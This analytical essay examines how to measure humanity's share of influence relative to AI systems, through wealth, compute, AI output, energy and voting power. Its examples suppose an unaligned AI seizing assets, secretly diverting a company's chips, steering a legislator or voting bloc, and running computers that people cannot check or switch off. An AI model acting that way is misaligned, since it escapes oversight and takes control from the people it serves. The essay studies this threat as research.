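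The wealth figures might not show beforehand that this was about to change. For example, if a data centre earns $10 a year, an AI with secure ownership that wants a 5% return would pay $200 for it. A human owner who also faces a 10% chance each year of losing it to AIs should value it at only about $67. The market price would still be $200, because AIs would pay that much. Statisticians would therefore record human-owned data centres at about three times what they were worth to human owners who planned to keep them. The owners could sell, but AIs could also seize the money they received.

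### What prices leave out

Even when property titles are secure, prices depend on who is buying and what the rules are. Trammell and Patel give the example of a few people who own all the oases in a desert, where water is expensive because it is scarce. If the owners all dig new oases until the desert becomes a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls by even more, so their combined income drops. Their share of market wealth could also fall, even though they own more water than before.

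Much of the price of a city house comes from its closeness to other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less after automation. They point out that the price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories started to fill the world. Families whose main asset is a house could therefore lose a large part of their share of wealth to the owners of such pasture, even if they sold nothing.

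Rules affect prices too. If an acre can earn at most $100 a year in rent and the government taxes it at $110, nobody will want to own it, however useful it is. A share's price can also fall while the company does better. A share that pays $5 a year costs $100 when investors expect a 5% return. If the payment doubles to $10 but investors can now get 20% elsewhere, the share is worth only $50. Statisticians also have to decide how to compare today's computer chips with faster ones that sell for the same price next year.

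A market price is the price of the next small sale, so it doesn't measure what a dominant owner could get for everything. Suppose people own 99% of a total of $100 trillion and decide to sell their whole share to AIs. The AIs have only $1 trillion, so people can't receive more than that without lending the buyers the money. The recorded $99 trillion is a fair way to compare one person's holdings with another's, but humanity as a whole could never sell its holdings for that much and spend the proceeds.

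A small holder doesn't have this difficulty, so its influence can exceed its share of wealth. If chips make up 5% of all wealth, an AI with 1% of all wealth could sell everything else it owned and buy a fifth of the world's chips, as long as its purchases didn't raise the price much. People couldn't do the same with their 99%, because there wouldn't be nearly enough chips to buy. They could bid up the price, but only if they realised that chips were worth more to the AI than their price.

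## Share of computing capacity and of AI output

AI systems run on chips, so an AI that could buy a fifth of the world's chips would have good reason to do so. With more chips, it could run more copies of itself, work longer on each problem, or train a successor. Computing capacity, or compute, therefore limits how much AI thinking can happen, and money can't raise that limit quickly. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, chip production now holds back the growth of AI compute, and new factories take years to build. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* adds a political reason to count compute, arguing that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of it.

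The basic unit of computing capacity is the operation per second, where an operation is a simple piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Because the totals are unwieldy, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, converts every chip in its *AI Chip Owners* database into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. It divides each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers, which are short and imprecise but good enough for much AI work, by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

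### Four shares of compute

In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. When a customer asks Anthropic's model to write a program, SpaceX owns the chip that runs the model, Anthropic rents it, and the customer decides what it works on. A share of compute could mean the share that someone owns, rents or directs. It could also mean the fraction of the world's thinking done by chips rather than human brains.

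The best data are on ownership. Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, puts the share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at over two thirds. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, because Meta owned about 10%, which leaves about 61% for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle combined.

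Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025. This leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a central estimate of about a third of China's total compute. Customs records, which track location rather than ownership, suggest that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Neither figure for China includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their own figures for China as lower bounds.

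Shares of use look quite different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The figure for DeepMind could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and outside customers. OpenAI owned very little of its hardware but used perhaps 10% to 15% of all AI compute in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

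It is harder to say whose instructions the chips follow. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion users. Those users choose the tasks, but OpenAI decides how its models respond and could stop serving any of them. An unaligned AI could gain control of compute without buying or renting any, by secretly using some of a company's chips for its own projects.

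People own all the companies in these figures, so humanity's share of chips is 100% when measured by ownership. But chips might come to do most of the world's thinking. Suppose that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 and that each did as much thinking as one human brain. With eight billion people alive, the chips did 0.2% of the total. If their number triples every year, as it did in 2025, they will do half of the total in under six years. If each chip matches 100 brains instead, the chips already did 17% and will reach half in about a year and a half. Nobody knows how many brains a chip matches, but an error of a factor of 100 changes the date when chips reach half by only about four years.

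### From electricity to AI output

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate how much AI the United States produces. They start with projections of data centres' electricity use and work out how many chips that electricity could run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* includes an example of a similar method. Suppose a company adds 100 megawatts of capacity in a year when Nvidia sells equal numbers of H100s, which need 1,500 watts each, and older A100s, which need 1,000. The H100s then use 60 megawatts and the A100s use 40, enough for 40,000 of each.

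The next step is to convert the number of chips into dollars using rental prices. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and an A100 for $1, running 40,000 of each for a year costs about $1.05 billion. Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest contract price they can find for each type of chip and keep it constant over time. They estimate that the US spent $219 billion on AI compute in 2025, up 142% from 2024. A separate estimate based on chip sales broadly supports this figure once adjusted for its worldwide coverage.

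Physical compute grew by 214%, to the equivalent of 10.7 million H100s. It grew faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar, so the average price of a unit of compute fell by about 23%. Using constant prices is a weakness, though, because a price rise increases spending without adding chips. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on a chip rose by about 30% in 2026.

The last step adjusts for quality. No good data exist on how companies divide their compute, so Korinek and McKelvey assume that half goes to training and research and half to inference (running finished models for users). For training, they use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds a year. Each chip then does nearly three times as much useful training as a year earlier. Since physical compute also tripled, training output grew about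 ninefold in 2025.

For inference, they group models by their scores on standard tests and track the price of the cheapest model in each group. The price per token, a fragment of a word, fell by about 97% a year, but answers also became 2.2 times longer each year. The effective price therefore fell by 94%, and a dollar bought about 16 times as much. Spending on inference rose 2.4-fold, so output grew about 39-fold. The average of 39-fold for inference and ninefold for training is about 24-fold, or growth of 2,271%.

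The even split is a reasonable guess for 2025, since it matches what Epoch found for OpenAI. But in 2024, OpenAI used more than half of its compute for research. If other companies did the same, inference grew even faster in 2025 than Korinek and McKelvey estimate.

Using benchmarks to stand in for value is a more serious problem. Korinek and McKelvey note that people often use powerful models for simple tasks that a weaker model could do just as well. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) similarly argues that extra speed and power may matter less to users after a certain level, so 2,000% more output may not be worth 2,000% more to them.

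### AI as a separate economy

Ordinary national accounts don't show most AI output separately, because it is used to make other products. If a law firm pays for an AI service and sells legal advice, only the advice counts as final output. To measure the AI sector separately, Korinek and McKelvey imagine that every data centre and AI lab is on an island and that all the people live elsewhere. The island imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. Its gross domestic product, which they call AI GDP, is the value of what it produces minus these imports.

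In 2025 the island spent $110 billion on training, which counts as investment in new models. It also earned $164 billion from services, assuming companies charge 1.5 times what the compute costs them. Subtracting $12 billion for electricity and $11 billion for labour leaves an AI GDP of $251 billion, close to the revenue of US passenger airlines. Chips don't change the total, because the island imports them and then counts them as an investment of equal value. Free chatbots are included, because the method starts from compute rather than from what users pay.

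Like capital's share of income, AI GDP doesn't depend on who owns the machines, so it could grow to 90% of the economy while humanity's share of wealth stayed at 100%. It is more useful as a measure of how much income people would lose if they no longer controlled the AI sector.

### Why one sector can have several sizes

After adjusting for quality, Korinek and McKelvey find that AI GDP grew by 2,658% in 2025. They put it at $31 trillion in 2023 dollars, which is more than the entire US economy produced in 2023. In 2025 dollars, it was $251 billion, or less than 1% of US GDP. Both dollar figures describe the same chips doing the same work. They differ because AI output became much cheaper between 2023 and 2025, and nobody could have sold that much AI at 2023 prices.

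Economists call this the index-number problem. To add up different goods, we have to value them at some set of prices, and when prices change a lot, the choice of which year's prices to use can determine the answer.

Suppose an economy produces only bread and AI answers. In the first year, people bake 90 loaves and AIs produce 10 answers, and each loaf and each answer costs $1. In the second year, people bake another 90 loaves at the same price, but AIs produce 1,000 answers at two cents each.

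| Prices used | AI's share in year 1 | AI's share in year 2 | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year's own | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Year 1 | 10% | 92% | 990% |
| Year 2 | 0.2% | 18% | 22% |

AI's share rises from 10% to either 18% or 92%, depending on which prices are used, even though the numbers of loaves and answers are the same in both cases. The first year's prices give the larger share because they value a thousand answers as if answers were still scarce. The Fisher index, a common compromise, takes the geometric mean of the last two growth factors in the table and gives growth of about 265%.

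The same problem affects Korinek and McKelvey's headline figure. They get 24-fold growth in total output by weighting training and inference by the previous year's spending. Using 2025 prices instead gives about 14-fold growth, because inference became so cheap that it counts for less. The Fisher index gives about 18-fold.

Statisticians also have to choose whether to adjust for quality. If the second year's answers are twice as good, a statistician might count them as 2,000 answers at one cent each. AI's share at the first year's prices then rises from 92% to 96%, but its share at the second year's prices is still 18%, because people paid $20 for the answers either way.

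Estimates of the actual improvement in quality vary widely. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) finds that AI prices fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 if we follow the same models over time. This method misses improvements that come from new models, and companies mostly improve quality by releasing better models at similar prices. When Zhu compares models of equal estimated ability, prices fall by about 40% a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 80% to 90% a year.

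Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model at each level of quality, while Zhu's 40% covers the whole range of models on sale, over a later period. Replacing the 94% fall in Korinek and McKelvey's calculation with Zhu's 40% reduces the estimated growth in inference output in 2025 from 39-fold to about fourfold.

The choice of benchmarks also affects estimates of how much better one model is than another. Zhu's measure of ability relies on ten main benchmarks, and six of them show signs that models may have seen the questions during training. Removing those six barely changes the ranking of models, but in one version of the calculation it cuts the annual price fall from 59% to 32%.

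Prices from a given date seem the best choice for measuring humanity's share at that date, because they show what each party could get in exchange for its output. They also don't require anyone to decide how much better this year's AI is than last year's. But falling prices can hide growth in AI's abilities. Korinek and McKelvey compare AI to computer chips, which improved enormously for decades while remaining a modest share of GDP. If AI becomes a close substitute for human workers, they expect its price to fall more slowly or even to rise, and its measured share of the economy could then jump.

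### What equal numbers of chips can do

Better algorithms don't change anyone's share of compute as long as everyone has them. If all software becomes three times as efficient, someone with a tenth of the chips can still do a tenth of the work. But suppose an unaligned AI has 1% of the chips and algorithms two years ahead of everyone else's. If algorithms improve threefold each year, each of its chips does the work of nine of the others, and it can do about 8% of all the work.

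The pace of improvement is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives central estimates of fourfold and fivefold a year for two families of models, with ranges that together run from no improvement to tenfold. With tenfold improvement a year, the AI's two-year lead would let it do half of all the work with 1% of the chips. A count of chips is therefore a good forecast only if people can use the same algorithms as the AI.

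It may also matter whether a party's chips work together. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the gains from better algorithms depend on scale and have favoured developers with more compute. Suppose that doubling the size of a cluster raises its output 2.3-fold, and that an AI has one cluster of 100 chips while people have 9,900 separate chips. The AI has 1% of the chips but produces about 2.5% of the output. If people combined their chips into 99 clusters of 100, the AI's share of output would fall to 1%. Taylor's proof relies on the same grouping, but here people would have to actually combine their chips.

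H100-equivalents are also a rough measure of what a single chip can do, because they are based on top speed, and chips often have to wait for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. Two parties with equal numbers of H100-equivalents could therefore run quite different numbers of agents.

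Epoch's ownership figures also add up the chips sold in recent years, so they can include chips that have worn out or become obsolete. This causes little error at present because most of the compute is new. If the total triples in a year, two thirds of it is less than a year old. At that rate, someone who owns 10% of the world's compute and stops buying chips will have about 3% after a year and 1% after two, even if none of their chips breaks.

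Control over new chips may therefore matter more than ownership of old ones. A party that started with nothing but received every new chip for two years would end up with 89% of the total. This is somewhat plausible because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Counting chips gives idle ones the same weight as busy ones. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running, because installation takes months. The five leading AI developers were using about 6.1 million, or 31% of the compute sold but 38% to 51% of the compute in operation.

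An idle chip still gives its owner flexible influence if it is installed and could be switched on tomorrow, and much less if it is in a warehouse. But unlike money, computing time can't be saved for later. Suppose people have 99 chips and leave 80 of them idle for a year, while an AI runs its only chip all year. People have 99% of the capacity, but the AI does 5% of the year's computing, and switching on the idle chips next year won't recover the lost hours.

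## Share of energy, matter and free energy

Physical units don't depend on prices, laws or the existence of a market. They avoid the choice of prices that made AI's share of the bread economy either 18% or 92%, and they apply equally well to a power station in Ohio and to a star that nobody owns. They also stay constant over time. A joule will be the same amount of energy in a thousand years, when an H100-equivalent will mean little to anyone.

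### Flows, stocks and free energy

A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, and a watt is one joule per second. Energy flows, such as sunlight or the output of a power station, are measured in watts, while energy stocks, such as a coal seam or a charged battery, are measured in joules.

Comparing a flow with a stock requires choosing a period. Suppose people have a tank with a billion joules of fuel, and an AI has a solar panel that supplies 100 watts. Over one day, people have 99% of the energy available. After about four months, the panel has supplied as much as the tank contained, so humanity's share is 50%. Over a century, it is 0.3%.

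Matter can be measured in kilograms, and Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*² gives the energy equivalent of a kilogram as 9 × 10^16 joules. But the amount anyone can extract depends on the material, so two people who hold equal masses may be able to extract very different amounts of energy. Burning a kilogram of coal releases about 29 million joules, while fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium, as the Sun does, releases about 20 million times more. Iron nuclei are so tightly bound that neither fusing nor splitting them releases any energy.

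Counting joules has a similar problem, because energy never disappears. When a car burns a litre of petrol, the joules all remain as heat in the air and the road, but they can't move the car again. An engine can turn heat into work only by letting some of it flow to something colder. If the heat source is at *T*h kelvin and the surroundings are at *T*c kelvin, an ideal engine converts a fraction 1 − *T*c/*T*h of the heat. With surroundings at 300 K, about room temperature, 100 joules of heat from a source at 600 K can do 50 joules of work. The same amount of heat can do about 9 joules of work from a source at 330 K, and none from a source at 300 K.

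Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. For a system held at a constant temperature *T*, it is *F* = *U* − *TS*, where *U* is the system's energy and *S* is its entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from outside. The most work the system can do is the amount by which *F* falls.

Writers on the distant future often use negentropy instead, which is how far the combined entropy of a system and its surroundings is below its maximum. Multiplying this difference by the temperature of the surroundings gives the available work. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never falls, so once it reaches its maximum, no more work is possible, however much energy remains.

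### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who was interested in detecting radio signals from other civilisations, proposed classifying them by energy flow. A Type I civilisation uses about as much power as humanity did then, Type II uses the whole output of its star, and Type III uses the output of its galaxy. Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale:

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10

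Here *P* is power in watts. Sagan's version raises Type I to 10^16 watts, and each further type uses ten billion times as much power as the one before.

The world's total energy supply in 2025 was 655 exajoules, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). That is an average of 21 trillion watts, which puts humanity at 0.73 on Sagan's scale. This power is about 0.012% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and about five parts in 100 trillion of what the Sun gives off.

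The scale ranks civilisations by total energy use, so a civilisation's rating can rise while humanity's share falls. If an AI captured a tenth of the Sun's output and people went on using 21 trillion watts, *K* would rise to 1.96, but people would account for only about one part in two trillion of the energy used.

### How much computing a joule allows

Computers use up free energy, and physics sets a minimum for one basic operation. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

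*E* = *k* *T* ln 2

*T* is the temperature in kelvin, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Erasing a bit means resetting a memory cell to zero, whether it held a zero or a one. Two possible states become one, which lowers the cell's entropy by *k* ln 2. Since total entropy can't fall, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much.

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) calculate in *Photons = Tokens* that erasing one bit at 300 K takes at least 2.87 × 10^-21 joules. One joule therefore allows at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. At 3 K, close to the temperature of deep space, it allows up to 3.5 × 10^22, a hundred times as many. Refrigerating a computer on Earth to 3 K wouldn't help, because even an ideal refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 K to 300 K, which exactly cancels the gain.

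Two parties with the same amount of energy could therefore have unequal prospects if one of them lived somewhere colder. Measuring negentropy instead accounts for this difference, because dividing it by *k* ln 2 gives the maximum number of bits its holder can erase, regardless of temperature.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković argued in 2017 that an advanced civilisation could do about 10^30 times more computing if it waited to use its resources until the expanding universe had cooled. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel replied in 2019 that a computer can erase one bit of its memory at any time by using up one bit of negentropy elsewhere, so it doesn't have to send its waste heat into the cosmic background. If they are right, as the thermodynamics suggests, a party with 10% of all negentropy can do 10% of all possible erasures whether it acts now or waits.

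Landauer's limit doesn't apply to every kind of computing. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle calculate without erasing bits, except when correcting errors.

Today's machines use far more energy than the physical minimum. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that an AI model uses about 1.8 joules to produce a token. They treat a token as 12 bits, which gives a minimum of 3.4 × 10^-20 joules, so the model uses about 5 × 10^19 times the minimum. That minimum is very low because it counts the bits in the token but hardly any of the computation that produces it. Producing a token takes about a trillion arithmetic operations. If each of these erased just one bit, the minimum would be about three billionths of a joule, and today's machines would use about 600 million times that.

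### AI's share of the world's energy

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (about 1.7 exajoules) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Much of it went to ordinary computing such as email and online shopping. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) projects that AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of specialised AI chips, will use about 465 terawatt-hours in 2030. This is more than three times their 2025 use, which implies that they used roughly 150 terawatt-hours that year.

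The share depends on which total is used. World electricity consumption was 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), while power stations generated 32,132. Some of the difference is lost as heat in the wires on the way to customers. Primary energy is a much larger total, because it includes fuel for cars, furnaces and boilers. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) explains that about two thirds of primary energy turns into waste heat before doing anything useful.

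| Total for 2025 | All data centres | AI-focused data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumed | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Electricity generated | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Primary energy | 0.27% | 0.08% |
| Useful energy (a third of primary) | 0.8% | 0.25% |

The IEA itself puts data centres at 1.5% of world electricity demand. Its central projection has them reaching about 3% by 2030.

These figures are less certain than the physics behind them. Evans and Nam report that the Energy Institute counts 788 terawatt-hours for data centres in 2025, over 60% more than the IEA. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) also gives a lower total for world energy supply, just over 600 exajoules compared with the IEA's 655. That gap is nearly 30 times as large as the IEA's figure for all data centres.

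Primary energy also depends on an accounting rule. Statisticians count the energy in the coal that enters a power station, but only the electricity that comes out of a solar panel. If a coal plant turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, a data centre that uses 100 units of its power accounts for 250 units of primary energy. If the data centre switches to solar power, it accounts for only 100, although its computers are doing the same work. The Energy Institute used to avoid this by counting solar and wind power as the amount of fuel needed to generate the same electricity, but it dropped that method in 2025.

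AI's energy use can also be compared with that of human brains. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so eight billion of them use about 1,400 terawatt-hours a year. AI-focused data centres use 150, or about 10% of the combined total. If they reach 465 terawatt-hours in 2030 and the population stays the same, their share will be 25%. Because this calculation compares only energy use, it doesn't require an estimate of how many brains a chip matches, but it also ignores how much thinking the energy produces.

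Estimating output from energy is unreliable even for AI alone. Litowitz and colleagues' figures imply that the electricity US AI systems used in 2024 could have produced 44,500 tokens a day for every person in the world. They estimate that people actually received about 125 a day each in the middle of that year. Training and errors in the estimates seem likelier to explain most of this gap than a shortage of hardware, which they conclude was holding AI back, because some hardware must have used that electricity.

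All these shares describe the energy that machines use, and as with chips, people still own all of it.

### People's share of plant growth

Ecologists have measured humanity's physical share of the Earth for decades. Plants capture energy from sunlight, use some of it to stay alive, and put the rest into growth, which feeds nearly every animal on land. Human appropriation of net primary production is the fraction of this growth that people take or prevent.

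*Human Appropriation of the Products of Photosynthesis* (Vitousek et al., 1986) estimated humanity's share of plant growth on land in three ways. People and their livestock directly consumed about 4%, as food, fodder and wood. Counting everything that grew on land given over to human use, such as the stalks and roots of crops, raised the share to about 31%. Adding the growth lost because people replaced forests with less productive farms, pastures and cities raised it to nearly 40%.

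Later estimates define the appropriated share more precisely, as what would grow if people had never changed the land, minus what remains for other species after the harvest. If a forest would have grown 100 tonnes a year, and the farm that replaced it grows 70 and harvests 50, other species get 20 tonnes and people have appropriated 80%. If fertiliser then raises the farm's growth to 120 tonnes and its harvest to 80, other species get 40 tonnes, and the appropriated share falls to 60% even though the harvest is larger.

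On this definition, Haberl and colleagues (2007) put the worldwide share at about 24% in the year 2000. Harvests made up 53% of it, reduced growth on land that people had altered made up 40%, and fires that people had started made up the rest. Krausmann and colleagues (2013) found that the share had risen from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005, while the population grew fourfold and economic output 17-fold.

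Share of energy is a poor measure of influence. Other species get about three quarters of the plant growth on land, but they have much less than three quarters of the influence over what happens to it. People could clear most of the remaining forests if they chose to. Their influence over the land is much larger than their share of its energy, and it has probably grown much faster. Similarly, an AI could use a small share of the world's energy and still have a large part in deciding how people use theirs.

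### Cases that test the unit

The Sahara covers about nine million square kilometres and receives roughly 2,200 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre each year. Someone who owned 1% of it would receive over 700 exajoules a year, more than the world's energy supply. But without solar panels, the light only warms the sand, and the heat escapes into space. The owner has the influence of someone with a lot of cheap land, so their share of physical energy greatly overstates their influence. A better measure would count the energy that panels capture and treat the rest as an option to build more panels.

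Energy use can also overstate the influence of someone who uses energy inefficiently, just as a chip count does for someone with outdated algorithms. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, an unaligned AI with 10% of the electricity and software a year ahead of everyone else's would do 53% of the AI work.

Counting the fuel each party still has gives a better measure, because a wasteful party's share falls as it uses up its stock. Parties with equal stocks may still have unequal prospects while one is more efficient. But people can copy better technology, and if both parties eventually approach the same physical limits, they will get about the same use out of each joule.

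A fuel store that nobody can reach shouldn't count for now. Suppose a gas field is so deep that bringing up 100 joules of gas takes 120 joules of work, so anyone who drilled it would lose energy. If people have 99 units of usable fuel, an AI has one, and the field contains 9,900, then including the field cuts humanity's share from 99% to just under 1%, although nobody's position has changed. But if the AI then discovers a way to drill that uses little energy and takes the whole field, it will have 99% of all the fuel. The field doesn't add to anyone's present influence, but it matters a great deal who is likely to reach it first.

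The hardest case is a power station that supplies an AI's data centre while people control the switch. The AI uses all the electricity and decides what to compute, but people can cut the power. Their influence depends on whether they are willing to do so, but the amount of energy the AI uses is the same either way. If they are willing, the AI can keep only the projects that they know about and tolerate, so its share of the energy overstates its influence. If a hospital depends on the AI and people would never dare to cut it off, the switch gives them very little influence.

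### The case for free energy in the very long run

Free energy may still be the right unit for the distant future. Every lasting activity uses it, including computing, repairing machines and keeping people alive, and nothing can replace it once it is used up. It is also flexible, since the same store could power a hospital or a factory. A star's fuel will be useful to any owner who can extract its energy, whereas a dollar is useful only while someone will accept it, and a chip only until it wears out or becomes obsolete.

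Free energy also limits how long people can live. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 3.2 billion joules a year. With technology that wasted nothing, 3.2 trillion joules could keep someone alive for a thousand years, and a thousand times as much could keep them alive for a million. Luxuries such as a larger house may soon stop adding much to a person's life, but extra years might not. On this view, someone with one galaxy would be far richer than anyone today but could live only about a thousandth as long as someone with a thousand galaxies. People who hold the proportional view of value have a similar reason to care about shares of free energy, because it also limits how many good lives a region can support.

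The main reply is that free energy measures what could happen and leaves out who decides. Two groups might hold equal numbers of stars while one takes orders from the other, and the physical count would still give each group half. Litowitz and colleagues make the related point that having more computing doesn't settle which questions are worth asking.

This reply doesn't refute the argument about limits. If people end up with only 1% of all free energy, they can't do more than 1% of the erasures, however much authority they have over it. Free energy therefore limits what people can do with their own holdings, and a very low share would be strong evidence that they had lost influence. A high share is much weaker evidence that they have kept it. People might own 99% of the stars, and so 99% of the free energy, but let an AI write the programs for every computer that the stars power, without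 being able to check them or switch them off. The AI would then decide how to use nearly all of humanity's share.

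## Share of political and coercive power

People can own energy without deciding what it powers. Governments make many of those decisions, so another way to measure humanity's influence is by its share of political power.

Political power is harder to divide into shares than energy. A party that falls from 51% of the seats in a parliament to 49% can lose most of its control over which laws pass. A country with a veto can block a decision that every other country supports. A president's power to send in the army depends on whether the soldiers obey.

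### Votes and voting power

Some political bodies give certain members more votes than others. A proposal passes if its supporters have at least a fixed number of votes, called the quota. The six countries that founded what is now the European Union used a rule of this kind from 1958 to 1972. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, Luxembourg had one, and the quota was 12. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) points out that Luxembourg's vote could never affect the outcome. It would have mattered only if the other supporters had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because every other country had an even number.

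Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's 1954 paper *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* proposed a way to measure voting power. In their model, parties join the supporters of a proposal one at a time, and the party whose votes bring the total up to the quota is pivotal. A party's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which it is pivotal.

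The Banzhaf index is instead based on the groups of parties that could pass a proposal. A party's index is the number of these groups that would fail if it left, divided by the sum of those numbers for all parties.

*Power in Weighted Voting Systems* (Brodie, 2011) compares the two indices using a well-known example in which three parties have 50, 49 and 1 votes and the quota is 51. The parties can join a coalition in six orders. The largest party is pivotal in the four orders where it doesn't come first. When it comes first, the next party to join brings the total to at least 51, so the other two are pivotal once each. The Shapley–Shubik values are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

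The Banzhaf index measures how often each party is essential to a group that can pass a proposal. There are three such groups: the two largest parties, the largest and the smallest, and all three together. The largest party is essential to all three groups and each of the others to only one, so the values are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. On either index, the party with one vote has as much power as the party with 49.

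Suppose an AI controls the party with one vote. No AI can vote in a parliament today, but a legislator who always followed an AI's instructions would have the same effect. People would then have 99% of the votes but only 5/6 of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index. Small changes to the example can double the AI's power or remove it.

| Votes of the human parties | Votes of the AI's party | Quota | AI's Shapley–Shubik index |
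|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 49 | 1 | 51 | 1/6 |
| 50, 49 | 1 | 52 | 0 |
| 51, 48 | 1 | 51 | 0 |
| 49, 49 | 2 | 51 | 1/3 |
| 33, 33, 33 | 1 | 51 | 0 |

A small AI faction gains power when people are almost evenly split. If people instead form three equal parties, the faction has no power, because any two parties can win without it and no single party can win even with its support. In the original example, raising the quota by one vote also makes the faction powerless. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (2014) notes that studies of real voting systems have found similarly dramatic effects from changing the quota.

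Vote share can be a better guide to power in bodies with many parties. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) cites a proof that if the parties' shares of the vote are drawn at random, the expected ratio of Shapley–Shubik power to votes approaches one as the number of parties grows. But vote share could still mislead if an AI controlled a single disciplined bloc while people voted as individuals.

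Suppose a company has 100 voting shares and needs 51 votes to pass a decision. An AI controls 20 shares, and 80 people own one each. The AI's Shapley–Shubik index is about 25%, not much more than its share of the votes, but its Banzhaf index is 62%. The Banzhaf index assumes that each person votes independently, as if by tossing a coin. The people then usually split almost evenly, and the AI's 20 votes decide the result 97% of the time.

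The Banzhaf index may be the better guide here. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), which studies the International Monetary Fund, advises against the Shapley–Shubik index for bodies with a few large members and many small ones, because it tends to underestimate the largest member's influence. Felsenthal and Machover cite a study of large companies in which the Banzhaf index agreed better with experts' views of the biggest shareholders than the Shapley–Shubik index did.

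The 97% figure depends on people voting independently, though. The AI can decide questions that divide people, but if all 80 oppose a proposal, they outvote the AI 80 to 20.

### Why voting power doesn't add up

The geneticist Lionel Penrose had begun working on a different measure in the 1940s. It starts from how often a voter would be on the winning side if everyone voted at random. Someone whose vote never matters still wins half the time by luck, so Penrose subtracted the luck:

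*ψ* = 2*r* − 1

Here *r* is the fraction of all possible votes in which the voter is on the winning side. Under the 1958 rule, the six countries could vote in 64 different ways. Luxembourg was on the winning side in 32 of them, so its *ψ* is zero, and France was on the winning side in 42, so its *ψ* is 5/16. A voter's *ψ* also equals the probability that the voter could change the result by switching sides. Dividing each voter's *ψ* by the total for all voters gives the Banzhaf index.

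Felsenthal and Machover warn against adding up individual voting power scores. Under the 1958 rule, France, Germany and Belgium had scores of 5/16, 5/16 and 3/16, which add up to 13/16, but a bloc of the three that always voted together would have had only 12/16. Humanity's power also depends on whether people act together, so it is not the sum of each person's power.

Voters' scores on the Banzhaf index always add up to one, so the index can stay the same when everyone's power changes. Suppose two people and an AI have one vote each. Under majority rule, each voter has a *ψ* of 1/2. If the rule changes to unanimity, each has a *ψ* of 1/4. Humanity's share on the Banzhaf index is 2/3 under both rules, even though each person is half as likely to decide the result under unanimity.

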